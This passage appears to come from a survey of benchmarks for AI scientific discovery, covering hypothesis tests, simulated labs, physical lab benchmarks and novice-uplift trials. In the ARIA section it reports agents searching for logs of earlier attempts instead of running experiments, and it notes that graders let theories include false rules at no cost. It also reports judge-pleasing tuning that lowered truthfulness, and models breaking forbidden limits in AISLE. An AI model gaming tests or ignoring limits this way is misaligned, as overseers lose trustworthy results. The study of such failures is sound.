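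A simulation's results also depend on how accurate its rules are. In *Agentic supervision of iterative assay design in high-throughput regulatory genomics*, an agent's designs beat a set of human-designed strategies, but a program predicted the measurements. An agent could score well in such a test by exploiting the program's errors.

Simulations limit what a model can propose. SciGym allows changes only to the starting amounts, EDB-Bio offers 16 experiments, and a replay of old data contains only what someone has already measured. ARIA's virtual worlds have three to six instruments each. Gamow LabBench lets an agent propose any experiment, but when the proposal differs from the laboratory's decision, its result is unknown unless someone runs it.

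## Generating hypotheses and predicting results

Hypothesis generation is the ability to propose a testable explanation or prediction that the task does not contain. For example, a scientist who weighs water to find out why a dilution failed has already thought of at least one explanation. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this ability from ideation, which is the search for new research directions, mostly in existing papers. A research direction can be good without explaining anything, and an explanation can be good even if it interests only one laboratory.

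Benchmark scores often merge four properties of a hypothesis: whether it is novel (nobody has proposed it before), plausible (it fits what people already know), testable (some feasible observation could count against it), and true. For example, a hypothesis might be that the last tube of the food-dye dilution is too dark because dye clings to the outside of the pipette tip.

| Hypothesis | Novel | Plausible | Testable | True |
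|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye clings to the outside of the tip | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pipette delivers more than its setting | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone made a mistake that left no trace | No | Yes | No | No |
| The dye makes copies of itself | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The top two rows differ only in truth, so choosing between them requires an experiment. Novelty and plausibility can also conflict, because a correct new explanation may at first seem to contradict what is known.

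Predicting the result of someone else's experiment is a different ability from generating a hypothesis. A scientist might ask a model whether wiping the pipette tip before each transfer will make the last tube lighter. The scientist already suspects that the tip matters, so the model only has to predict the result.

### Recovering a published hypothesis

The easiest source of answers for a benchmark of hypothesis generation is the scientific literature. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines. It assumes that most hypotheses combine a research question with "inspirations", pieces of knowledge from other papers. A model has to find the inspirations, combine them into a hypothesis and rank the candidate hypotheses. When GPT-4o could pick only 4% of a list of papers, it found 45.7% of the real inspirations, while random picks would find about 4%.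 That is impressive for an older model, but the list always contained the right papers, whereas a scientist has to find them in the whole literature.

Contamination is the obvious danger. Liu and colleagues used only papers from 2024 onwards, which protected the test for the models of that time. Newer models may have been trained on those papers, so they could answer the same questions from memory.

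Another weakness is that only the published answer counts as correct. *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data driven biological discovery* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) turns the conclusions of 41 studies of gene activity in single cells into 193 multiple-choice questions, so the model never has to propose a conclusion itself. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that treating a paper's explanation as the truth favours one interpretation of the data and rewards familiarity with the paper.

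### Rating ideas

Raters can give credit for hypotheses that no paper contains. For *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 988 cases from documents such as research papers and accident reports, keeping the facts and removing the conclusions. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses, and a judge model compared them in pairs on qualities such as insight and grounding in the facts. Hypotheses drawn from the original documents, entered anonymously, came fourth overall, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and sixth in biomedicine.

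This doesn't show that the three models had better explanations than the scientists and investigators, because the judge did not assess whether the explanations were true. Its ranking of the models agreed closely with human experts' ranking overall (Kendall's tau of 0.90), but much less closely in biomedicine (0.53). Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge favored the hypotheses that experts found convincing. Scoring each answer from 1 to 5 was even less useful, because at least 95% of the judge's scores in the scientific fields were 4 or higher.

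In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the effect of tuning a system to please a judge. They used tables recording the performance of thousands of machine-learning designs, so a program could check a model's claims, such as that a certain change helps more when another setting is high. A second model revised the system's instructions and workflow to raise a judge's ratings for novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. This was a single tuning run with no laboratory work, but it is direct evidence that a system can become more convincing while becoming less accurate.

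Yang and Shi also propose a score that keeps truth and surprise in view together:

R = Σ (Tᵢ − πᵢ)

Each claim i adds Tᵢ − πᵢ to the score. Tᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and πᵢ is the probability that a panel of other models gave the claim, corrected for how often such estimates turn out right. A true claim rated 90% likely adds 0.1, a true claim rated 20% likely adds 0.8, and a false claim rated 20% likely subtracts 0.2. If the panel's probabilities are accurate, a list of unlikely claims will average zero, so a model can't raise its score just by making outlandish claims. But scoring requires knowing whether each claim is true. A specialist may also already know that a claim the panel rated unlikely is true.

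Human ratings of untested ideas are also unreliable. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas in language processing, 19 from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent an average of 103 hours each, and reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares those scores with earlier ratings of the ideas alone, on a ten-point scale.

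| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every quality. The AI ideas also had lower final scores, but this is weaker evidence because the difference isn't significant when each idea counts once. The fall in novelty is odd, since carrying out an idea can't make it less new. Stricter reviewing in the second round probably doesn't explain it, because the human ideas kept their novelty score. It is more likely that the first reviewers mistook unfamiliar descriptions for new ideas.

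All these projects needed only a computer, and the model dates from 2024. A laboratory version of the study would cost much more, and it would have to distinguish bad ideas from good ones that failed because of a technical mistake.

### Discovering hidden rules

Liu and colleagues made up rules for HypoBench, such as that a college admits students with an A in mathematics, and generated examples that follow them, so they knew the correct hypotheses in advance. The best method recovered 93.8% of the rules in the simplest datasets and 38.8% in the hardest, which had features such as noise, irrelevant details and rules that combine several conditions. A person would guess some of these rules without seeing any data, so a model may get credit for common sense.

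Open-ended answers are hard to grade even when the truth is known. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) points out that a proposal can be valid without matching a planted hypothesis, or can name the right variables and get the direction wrong. Xie and colleagues address this by scoring the predictions that follow from a hypothesis. For example, wiping the pipette tip should make the last tube lighter if dye clings to the tip, but should make no difference if the pipette delivers too much. A grader can compare such predictions regardless of how the hypothesis was worded.

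MechHypoBench has 300 tasks. Each combines a mechanism from a published paper with an unrelated real dataset and uses neutral names that hide the source. The mechanism generates the responses that the agent has to explain. A separate model then receives only the agent's hypothesis and predicts whether a response will rise, fall or stay the same under conditions the agent has not seen. The table shows how often those predictions were right.

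| What the separate model read | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The true mechanism with its equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| The true mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Hypotheses from the best agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| A mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The fair comparison for an agent is the mechanism in words, and even the best agent scored far below it. General agents that used other models scored below the mismatched mechanism on hard tasks, partly because some tasks produced no valid answer. Between 11 and 86 of the 300 tasks failed in this way, depending on the agent, and Xie and colleagues scored them as if the hypothesis were blank. In a smaller test, two agents scored 10 percentage points higher when given summaries of the patterns in the data, so some of the difficulty lay in finding the pattern rather than explaining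 it.

### ARIA's virtual worlds

An agent in MechHypoBench analyses existing data. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which the agent also runs the experiments. ARIA built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so knowledge of real science can mislead the agent. NewtonBench, which the survey *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) lists among tests of discovery, similarly alters the laws of physics.

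ARIA's agent, Albert, is a language model in several roles. It proposes competing hypotheses as the theorist, chooses one to test as the director, and runs the experiment on mock instruments as the technician. This cycle can go on for 24 hours, and then Albert submits a theory. Model graders count the rules that the theory states exactly, and people checked many of the graders' results.

ARIA tested only GPT and Gemini models. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics. ARIA reports a large improvement over the six months before June 2026.

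The success in chemistry is evidence that models can do more than restate rules they have read. It is weaker evidence that they can invent a new kind of rule, because ARIA keeps the rules secret, so outsiders can't judge how unusual they are.

ARIA's scoring is generous in two ways. It runs each model three times in each world and counts only the best run. A model with a 50% chance of finding each of five rules would average 2.5 rules per run, but its best of three runs would average 3.4. An agent could also add any number of false rules to its theory without losing points. ARIA acknowledges this second problem and describes a plan to penalise false claims.

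In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another.

ARIA states that its results concern scientific search under controlled hidden rules, not real-world discovery from start to finish. It also cautions that models that help build such worlds might make them easier for other models. In this artificial set-up, Albert can also assume that a short list of rules exists and that its instruments can reveal them, an advantage that a laboratory does not offer.

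### Predicting the results of real experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) is an early test of prediction. Models and experts read two versions of a recent paper's abstract and had to pick the one with the real result. The models did better, but with only two versions, a guess is right half the time.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. A model receives the set-up and predicts the result by choosing an option, giving a number or writing a short answer. In one example from the paper, the model has to predict which of several protective chemicals will best help a marine worm's larvae survive freezing, and the correct answer is that they work equally well.

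Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts working in their own subfields scored about 20%. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options. Someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score roughly 10% to 13%, barely below the weakest models. Scientists seldom run and publish an experiment whose result everyone could have predicted, so the low scores don't show that models or experts understand little.

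The larger difference was in calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The second group can't have made up more than a quarter of the questions, or the experts' overall score would have been above 20%. Models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' confidence to decide which experiments to skip, but not the models'. However, models did better on questions that experts rated as predictable, so an expert could help decide when to trust a model's answer.

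Sehwag and colleagues used only papers that appeared after March 2025 and turned off web search so that models could not look up the results. These precautions work only for models trained before the papers came out. The tested models, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the newest, and testing later ones would require new questions.

### From single questions to projects

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tested whether success on questions carries over to research projects. Their Scientific Discovery Evaluation has 1,125 questions from 43 research scenarios in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. GPT-5 averaged 0.658 across the scenarios, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. It scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule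 to the ingredients for making it) but only 0.23 on identifying a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum.

That gap is too large to be due to chance, given 48 questions in the first scenario and 31 in the second. The format of the questions might explain part of it, since the benchmark mixes multiple choice with short answers. Either way, the average is a poor guide for a chemist who needs help with spectra.

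The evaluation also includes eight projects in which a model proposes something, receives the result of a simulation or other computation and tries again. In one project, models searched 1.37 million metal compounds for those whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best compound within 100 proposals, whereas a set of 100 random picks would include it about once in 13,700 tries. Yet no model had done well on questions about such compounds. In retrosynthesis, by contrast, models that scored well on the questions failed to beat traditional programs at planning whole routes, largely because their routes contained invalid molecules or reactions.

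Feedback after each proposal probably makes up for some missing knowledge, while a long plan fails if any one step is invalid. Song and colleagues used a single search procedure that kept the best candidates from each round, so the compounds were not the result of the models alone. In many of these projects, a "hypothesis" is only a candidate, such as a molecule, so a model can succeed without explaining anything, as in the gene-hit searches described earlier. The same is true of a second test by ARIA, in which Albert mixes 40 virtual compounds to make the best material.

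Song and colleagues also found that leading models from different companies often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a hypothesis is true, which is another reason to distrust ratings by model judges.

### When an unpublished study confirms a model's proposal

Suppose a laboratory discovers that a food dye fades in one brand of plastic tube because the plastic releases a substance that destroys the dye. Before the laboratory publishes this, a scientist tells a model that the dye fades, and the model proposes the same explanation. This looks like a strong example of hypothesis generation, because the model can't have read the study.

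A model that seems to predict a paper's result may have read something close to it, since results often appear in conference abstracts, theses or patents before the paper comes out. Ruling this out requires knowing when the model's training data ended and what the model found in any web search. The full prompt is also needed, because a scientist who knows the answer might hint at it in the question. On Gamow LabBench, adding a single sentence to the prompt changed GPT-6 Astra's decisions.

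If an earlier paper states that this plastic destroys this dye, the model may have recalled it. But if one paper reports that the plastic releases the substance and another that the substance destroys similar dyes, the model has connected two facts that nobody had put together. That should count as generation if, as ResearchBench assumes, most human hypotheses arise in the same way.

A model's apparent success also depends on how many hypotheses it proposes. If it lists 20 independent hypotheses and each has a 10% chance of being true, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. Reporting only the successful one makes the model look far better than it is. A report can avoid this by including the complete list and stating who chose the hypothesis and whether they already knew the result. The hypothesis also has to be specific, because a claim like "something in the tube affects the dye" would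 fit many different findings.

Even a specific and correct first answer may be obvious. To test this, scientists who don't know the result could propose their own explanations. If most of them named the plastic, the model's answer would show competence but little originality. A laboratory experiment can't settle this, because it tests whether a hypothesis is true, not where it came from. The same limit applies to the cloning mechanism that GPT-5 proposed, which the next section describes.

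One confirmed proposal can't show how often a model is right. A better test would use many unpublished studies, including some in which the obvious explanation turned out to be wrong. The model would have no web access, its training data would end before the studies began, and it would commit to one hypothesis for each study before seeing the results. Scientists with the same information would also commit to one hypothesis per study, to provide a success rate to compare with the model's.

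## Tests in which the experiment is carried out

Most tests that score measured physical results use a closed loop, in which the model receives each result and then proposes the next experiment. SciGym and ARIA's virtual worlds also use closed loops, but their experiments run only on a computer.

### What changes in a real laboratory

Physical measurements are noisy. If a scientist prepares the same mixture of food dyes twice, the two readings will differ slightly, so a small improvement may be luck. Equipment also drifts, so a pipette that was accurate in the first round may deliver too much by the tenth, which makes the early results misleading. Results vary between laboratories too, because their instruments differ.

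Real experiments take time and money, so most scores come from few attempts. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, with mathematics, where a program can check many candidate solutions at almost no cost.

Delay also makes planning harder. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) simulates a year in a greenhouse where an agent can't undo an experiment. Three low-cost language models planted in two batches, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted. They did clearly worse than Bayesian optimization.

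When an experiment is carried out, someone still has to interpret the instrument's reading. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, makes and tests new materials. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a 2023 paper reporting that A-Lab had made dozens of new materials within days. The paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore cites A-Lab as evidence that robots and software can work together in a laboratory, but not as evidence of how many new materials it made.

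To separate the model's contribution from that of the staff and equipment, researchers can have both people and a robot carry out the same proposal, or use the same equipment to run a procedure that is known to work. They also need to record any help from people. In A-Lab, for example, a graduate student gets an alert when a rack jams at night and can log in remotely to try to fix it.

### GPT-5 and a cloning procedure

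OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a study with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. The study tested whether GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, including the step in which bacteria take up the new plasmid. Bacteria that take it up grow into visible colonies. The score was the number of colonies from a fixed amount of DNA, compared with a standard commercial method. Sequencing confirmed the final clones.

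Scientists carried out every proposal. For joining the DNA, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten reactions per round and was given the best results after each round. For getting the DNA into bacteria, it proposed 13 procedures at once, with no earlier results to work from. The prompts followed a fixed form, and people added only answers to clarifying questions.

| Part of the procedure | Rounds | Proposals tested | Gain on validation |
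|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the DNA | 5 | 44 | 2.6-fold |
| Getting it into bacteria | 1 | 13 | 36-fold |
| Both together | | | 79-fold |

The two parts of the gain are closer to multiplicative, since 2.6 × 36 is about 94, although OpenAI calls the combined gain additive. Most of the 79-fold gain therefore comes from the part of the study that had no loop. The gain is evidence that GPT-5 can make good proposals, but it provides little evidence about whether the model learns from results.

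Even the 2.6-fold gain may not reflect learning. OpenAI does not report a control with shuffled results like the one Gupta and colleagues ran, so the gain could have come from prior knowledge and the number of attempts.

Validation mattered in this study because each reaction was measured only once in the screening stage, and picking the best of many single measurements tends to select one that is high by chance. If none of the 44 reactions were really better than the standard method and a measurement typically erred by 30%, the best of the 44 would still look about 66% better on average.

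OpenAI retested the top eight reactions, and many showed smaller effects. The retest confirmed the effect of one reaction from the fifth round. Each validated gain comes from three separate experiments, so it is more reliable than the screening results.

A retest corrects the final score but not the search that produced it, because a reaction that did well by luck in one round still influenced what GPT-5 proposed in the next. OpenAI suspects that occasional outliers kept one erratic family of reactions under consideration.

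The winning reaction adds two proteins to the standard mixture. With both, it did better than the standard method, but with only one it did worse, which is good evidence that the gain depends on the combination. The result also fits the proposed mechanism, in which one protein untangles the loose ends of the DNA and the other helps matching ends pair, though another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

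OpenAI knows of no laboratory method that uses the two proteins together in this way, but it lists studies of how they interact and a patent that mentions a similar pairing. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, Nikolai Eroshenko, Red Queen Bio's chief scientist, sees "some glimpses of creativity" in the result. Miles Wang of OpenAI calls it a novel improvement, but "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology".

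### The baseline, the goal and the robot

The size of the gain depends on what it is compared with. The standard method is convenient because it uses one step at one temperature, but OpenAI did not hold GPT-5 to either limit. Some of the gain may come from giving up that convenience. OpenAI expects the standard method to remain the better choice for most uses. A stronger comparison would give expert scientists, or a conventional search program, the same freedom and the same 57 attempts.

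People also chose the goal, so the study doesn't test whether GPT-5 could have identified a problem worth solving. Having 79 times as many correct colonies would hardly help a scientist who needs a single plasmid, because one correct colony is enough. The gain matters more for building large collections of DNA variants. The study covers only one gene and one plasmid.

Red Queen Bio and a partner, Robot on Rails, also built a robot that carries out protocols written in plain English. The robot ran the standard reaction and the best new reaction from the first round, and scientists ran both by hand. The new reaction produced 2.39 times as many colonies as the standard one when scientists ran them and 2.13 times as many when the robot did.

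These ratios are similar even though the robot's colony counts were only about a tenth of the scientists', because a ratio doesn't change when both counts fall by the same factor. If the scientists got 100 colonies with the standard method and 239 with the new one, the robot would have got about 10 and 21. The robot using the new method would therefore produce about a fifth as many colonies as a person using the standard one.

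Such a robot could still be useful for ranking protocols, but low colony counts make the ranking less certain, because a protocol that averages 10 colonies per plate will often produce 7 or 13 by chance.

### A comparison with another search method

DeepTech reports that GPT-5's protein project with Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. Researchers can find out whether another search method would do as well by giving both methods the same task on the same equipment.

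In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) carried out experiments on a small scale, mostly at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. A robot mixed water with red, yellow and blue food colouring, and an instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The goal was to match a target within the instrument's stated accuracy. Each campaign had 48 attempts and ran for about four hours without human help.

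Claude Opus 5 could write and run code to analyse the results, but nobody told it that the task involved colours. The table shows how many mixtures each method needed.

| Target | Bayesian optimization | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | Not matched in 48 | 11 |

Claude was faster than Bayesian optimization on all three targets, but each method had only one run per target. The two methods also started differently. Bayesian optimization began with 12 random mixtures, while Claude tested an equal mixture and then each liquid alone. On the first target, Claude succeeded before Bayesian optimization would have finished its random mixtures.

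The task may also favour a method that fits simple formulas. Since absorbance is roughly proportional to the amount of dye, a short program could measure each liquid alone and calculate the mixture. Claude showed a useful skill by trying such formulas without being told to. But Qin and colleagues didn't include such a program, so their study can't show that a language model beats the best conventional method for this task.

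### AISLE

AISLE (AI Scientists' Last Exam), published in November 2026, compares more models on a wider range of tasks. The institutions leading it include the University of New South Wales, the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley. Seven models sent proposals to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore, which ran 4,079 real experiments in 46,626 minutes, equivalent to about 16 days of continuous work for each of two instruments.

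AISLE scores four abilities, and the table gives an example of each.

| Ability | Example task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Match a colour by mixing eight ingredients | 0 of 54 runs met the strict standard |
| Robustness | Return to the target after an undisclosed pipetting error | 12 of 20 runs recovered |
| Reasoning from spectra and images | Work out how acidic a substance is from its spectra | 12 of 18 for the best model, 2 of 18 for the worst |
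| Safety, tested in simulation | Reach the target without entering a forbidden range | No run passed |

According to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, with 41.19 out of 100, among the models that completed all the physical tests. No model led on all four abilities, so the overall ranking depends on how the benchmark weights them.

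The site made a large difference. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the standard, compared with 15 on the corresponding task in Singapore. A model tested only in Singapore could therefore look much better than an equally good one tested only in Sydney.

GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimization in simulation but only 16.46 with real equipment. The model may have handled noisy results badly, or the strict standard may be hard to meet even with the right recipe. Running a known correct recipe many times at each site would help distinguish these explanations. If the recipe met the standard only 30% of the time, a low score would reflect the equipment more than the model.

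The Livermore study used nearly the same task as AISLE's four-ingredient test but gave a different impression of what models can do. In the Livermore study, Claude Opus 5 matched two of the three targets within 12 attempts, the limit for most of AISLE's optimization tasks. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and different standards for a match. A percentage from either study means little without the standard for a match and the limit on attempts.

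Another AISLE task involved dispensing measured amounts of resin. As the resin got thicker, the share of attempts that met the standard fell from 86.9% to 32.9% across all the models. Thick liquids cling and flow slowly, so success depends not only on choosing the right amount but also on how the equipment handles the material, which few written tests measure.

### Faulty equipment

In the robustness tests, the pipetting equipment began to deliver the wrong amounts partway through a run. Gemini, which had the best optimization score with real equipment, failed to recover in all three of its runs. This is weak evidence that Gemini has a particular problem with recovering, because a model that recovers 60% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in 16.

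The records of individual runs are more informative than these counts. In DeepTech, Claude retested an old recipe, got a clearly different result and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of inconsistency but attributed it to noise and never recovered.

机器之心 reports that models adjusted their recipes to compensate for faulty pipetting but showed little ability to identify the fault or ask for a calibration. Compensation can be enough to reach the target. Suppose the equipment delivers 5% too much blue dye, and a model asks for 95 microlitres instead of 100. The colour comes out right, but anyone who follows the recorded recipe with an accurate pipette will use 5% too little blue.

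A score based on the final colour counts this as a success. It may even discourage calibration, if checking the equipment uses up one of only 12 rounds. To test whether models can recognise a fault, a benchmark would need to let them request a calibration and would need to reward a correct diagnosis. Some runs should have no fault, just as some protocols should have no planted error.

### Forbidden colours and real hazards

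AISLE's safety test marks some ranges of colour as unsafe and gives the model those ranges in advance. A run passes only if it reaches the target without producing an unsafe colour. No run by any model passed. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 for optimization in simulation but 24.98 for safety.

A run that stayed safe but missed the target also failed, so the pass rate of zero doesn't mean that every run broke the rule. The rule also applies to every attempt, so if a model had a 10% chance of breaking it in each of 12 rounds, only about 28% of its runs would have no violations. However, 机器之心 reports that nearly all the models entered the forbidden ranges as they tried to get closer to the target.

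The test captures one real problem: relying too much on an uncertain prediction. In one run, GLM predicted that a new recipe would avoid the forbidden range, with a colour difference of about 1.02, but the simulation returned about 1.97. In the next round, GLM again predicted a safe result and again broke the rule. After the first mistake, a careful scientist would have left a wider margin, whether the risk was a forbidden colour or an overheated reaction.

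A forbidden colour is also a poor substitute for a hazard because a model can't use its knowledge of chemistry to recognise the danger. Nothing in chemistry makes one shade of green dangerous. In a real laboratory, a model often could recognise the danger, because many dangerous combinations are well known. Avoiding a forbidden colour may therefore be harder than avoiding a familiar hazard.

AISLE states exactly what is forbidden, which may make its hazards easier to avoid than unfamiliar ones, where a scientist may first have to notice that a plan is dangerous. But real laboratories also have protections that the test leaves out, such as equipment that shuts down when it overheats. The result is a reason not to rely on a model's promise to stay within limits, but it can't be used to estimate the chance of an accident.

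### Rehearsing an experiment in simulation

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) presents VERID, a Google system that keeps a virtual copy of the laboratory's equipment and contents. Every set of commands has to pass a virtual run before it runs on the real equipment.

The virtual run caught mistakes that would have stopped a real experiment. In one case, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 millimetres, but the trough is 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulator rejected the move and the agent switched to seven tips.

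The simulator did not catch a fault in a series of dye dilutions. Each of the 11 steps should have halved the concentration, but for three of the four dyes, each step reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.45 per step, the last well would be about 34 times too concentrated. The simulator tracked how much liquid each well held, but not how the dye spread within the liquid.

The agent detected the problem and gave poor mixing as the likely cause, which was partly right. A person then watched a side-view video of the wells and found that dense dye was staying at the bottom, where the tips drew it up again. Some tips were also pressing against the bottom of the wells. After the agent changed the protocol, the average dilution per step was 1.92- to 1.99-fold.

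A successful simulated run is evidence that a robot can carry out a plan, but weak evidence that the result will be correct. AISLE uses real measurements to adjust its simulations, which should bring them closer to reality for effects already observed. A simulation can still miss an effect that nobody has thought to include.

### Reaching a target and explaining the result

Most physical tests measure optimization, the search for conditions that come closest to a given target. Like the searches for gene hits, optimization doesn't require the model to explain its results. In the Livermore study, Claude matched all three colours without knowing that it was mixing dyes.

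A test may also measure only a small part of the real goal. 机器之心 describes a project in which Claude generated 318,000 protein designs. A laboratory tested 211 selected designs, and 17 of those (about 8%) bound to their target well enough to meet the project's standard. Anthropic notes that a protein that binds must still pass many other tests before it could become a treatment.

AISLE's acidity task goes further than optimization because the model has to infer a property of the substance, its pKa, from measurements at different levels of acidity. Some substances have more than one pKa, and some models reported the wrong number of values. The task therefore tests whether a model can draw a correct conclusion from physical evidence, although someone has already decided which property to look for.

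OpenAI's experiments with one protein at a time also tested an explanation for the gain. But OpenAI reports them as its own follow-up work, so they don't measure whether GPT-5 would have proposed them. Simulations suggest that models often fail to test their explanations. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated copies of real laboratories, found that Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting a mechanism without a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), which uses measurements from published experiments, grades what agents discover separately from what they learn.

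A physical benchmark could use the same division. VERID's failed dilution would make a good task, because people now know what went wrong. An agent could receive the original protocol and readings, request further measurements and name the cause. It would then predict how the dilution would change if the tips stayed clear of the bottom. The robot could run that experiment to check the prediction.

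## Whether models help people at the bench

In the physical tests so far, trained staff or robots carried out the model's proposals. Many people who ask a model for help are less skilled, and they also decide what to ask and which advice to follow. Researchers measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance from having access to a model, by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't.

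Uplift is either the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁/p₀, where p₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ is the share who succeed without it. In this invented example, three kinds of people use the same model to find a fault in the food-dye dilution.

| Person | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |
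| Biology student | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 2.3 |
| Experienced technician | 90% | 92% | 2 points | 1.02 |

The beginner can't describe the fault well enough to get useful advice, the student can, and the technician hardly needs any. The model's benchmark score is the same in every row. That score doesn't include p₁ or p₀, so it can't give the uplift. The ratio can fall below 1 if people follow wrong advice they would not have found elsewhere.

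According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organisations count any gain in human performance as uplift, while others reserve the term for harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the gain from one version of a model to the next, which involves no people.

### What text can teach

People who expect models to give little uplift at the bench usually cite tacit knowledge, or skill learned by doing. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three kinds of tacit knowledge, and text can help with each to a different extent.

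Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but often hasn't. One example in the dye dilution is that the pipette tip should only just enter the liquid, so that little dye clings to the outside. A model can supply such details if they appear in its training data or other input, or if it can infer them.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as releasing a pipette's plunger at a steady speed. Text can describe the movement and help a beginner recognise a mistake, but the beginner still has to practise.

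Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a group. One colleague may know that the balance reads slightly high, and another may know which bottle of dye is old. A model can use such facts only if someone supplies them.

Jia and colleagues estimate that people learn manual techniques such as pipetting within days under supervision or weeks alone, but take years to learn to diagnose failures that no document covers. A two-month trial can therefore test whether a model helps beginners with routine skills, but it provides little evidence about expert judgement.

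### A trial with 153 novices

Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest so far, a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One group, of 77 people, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had language models blocked. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups too large to be luck would be due to model access.

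Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, worked without guidance and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which Active Site registered in advance, was success on all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and production.

| Novice task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | 95% interval |
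|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

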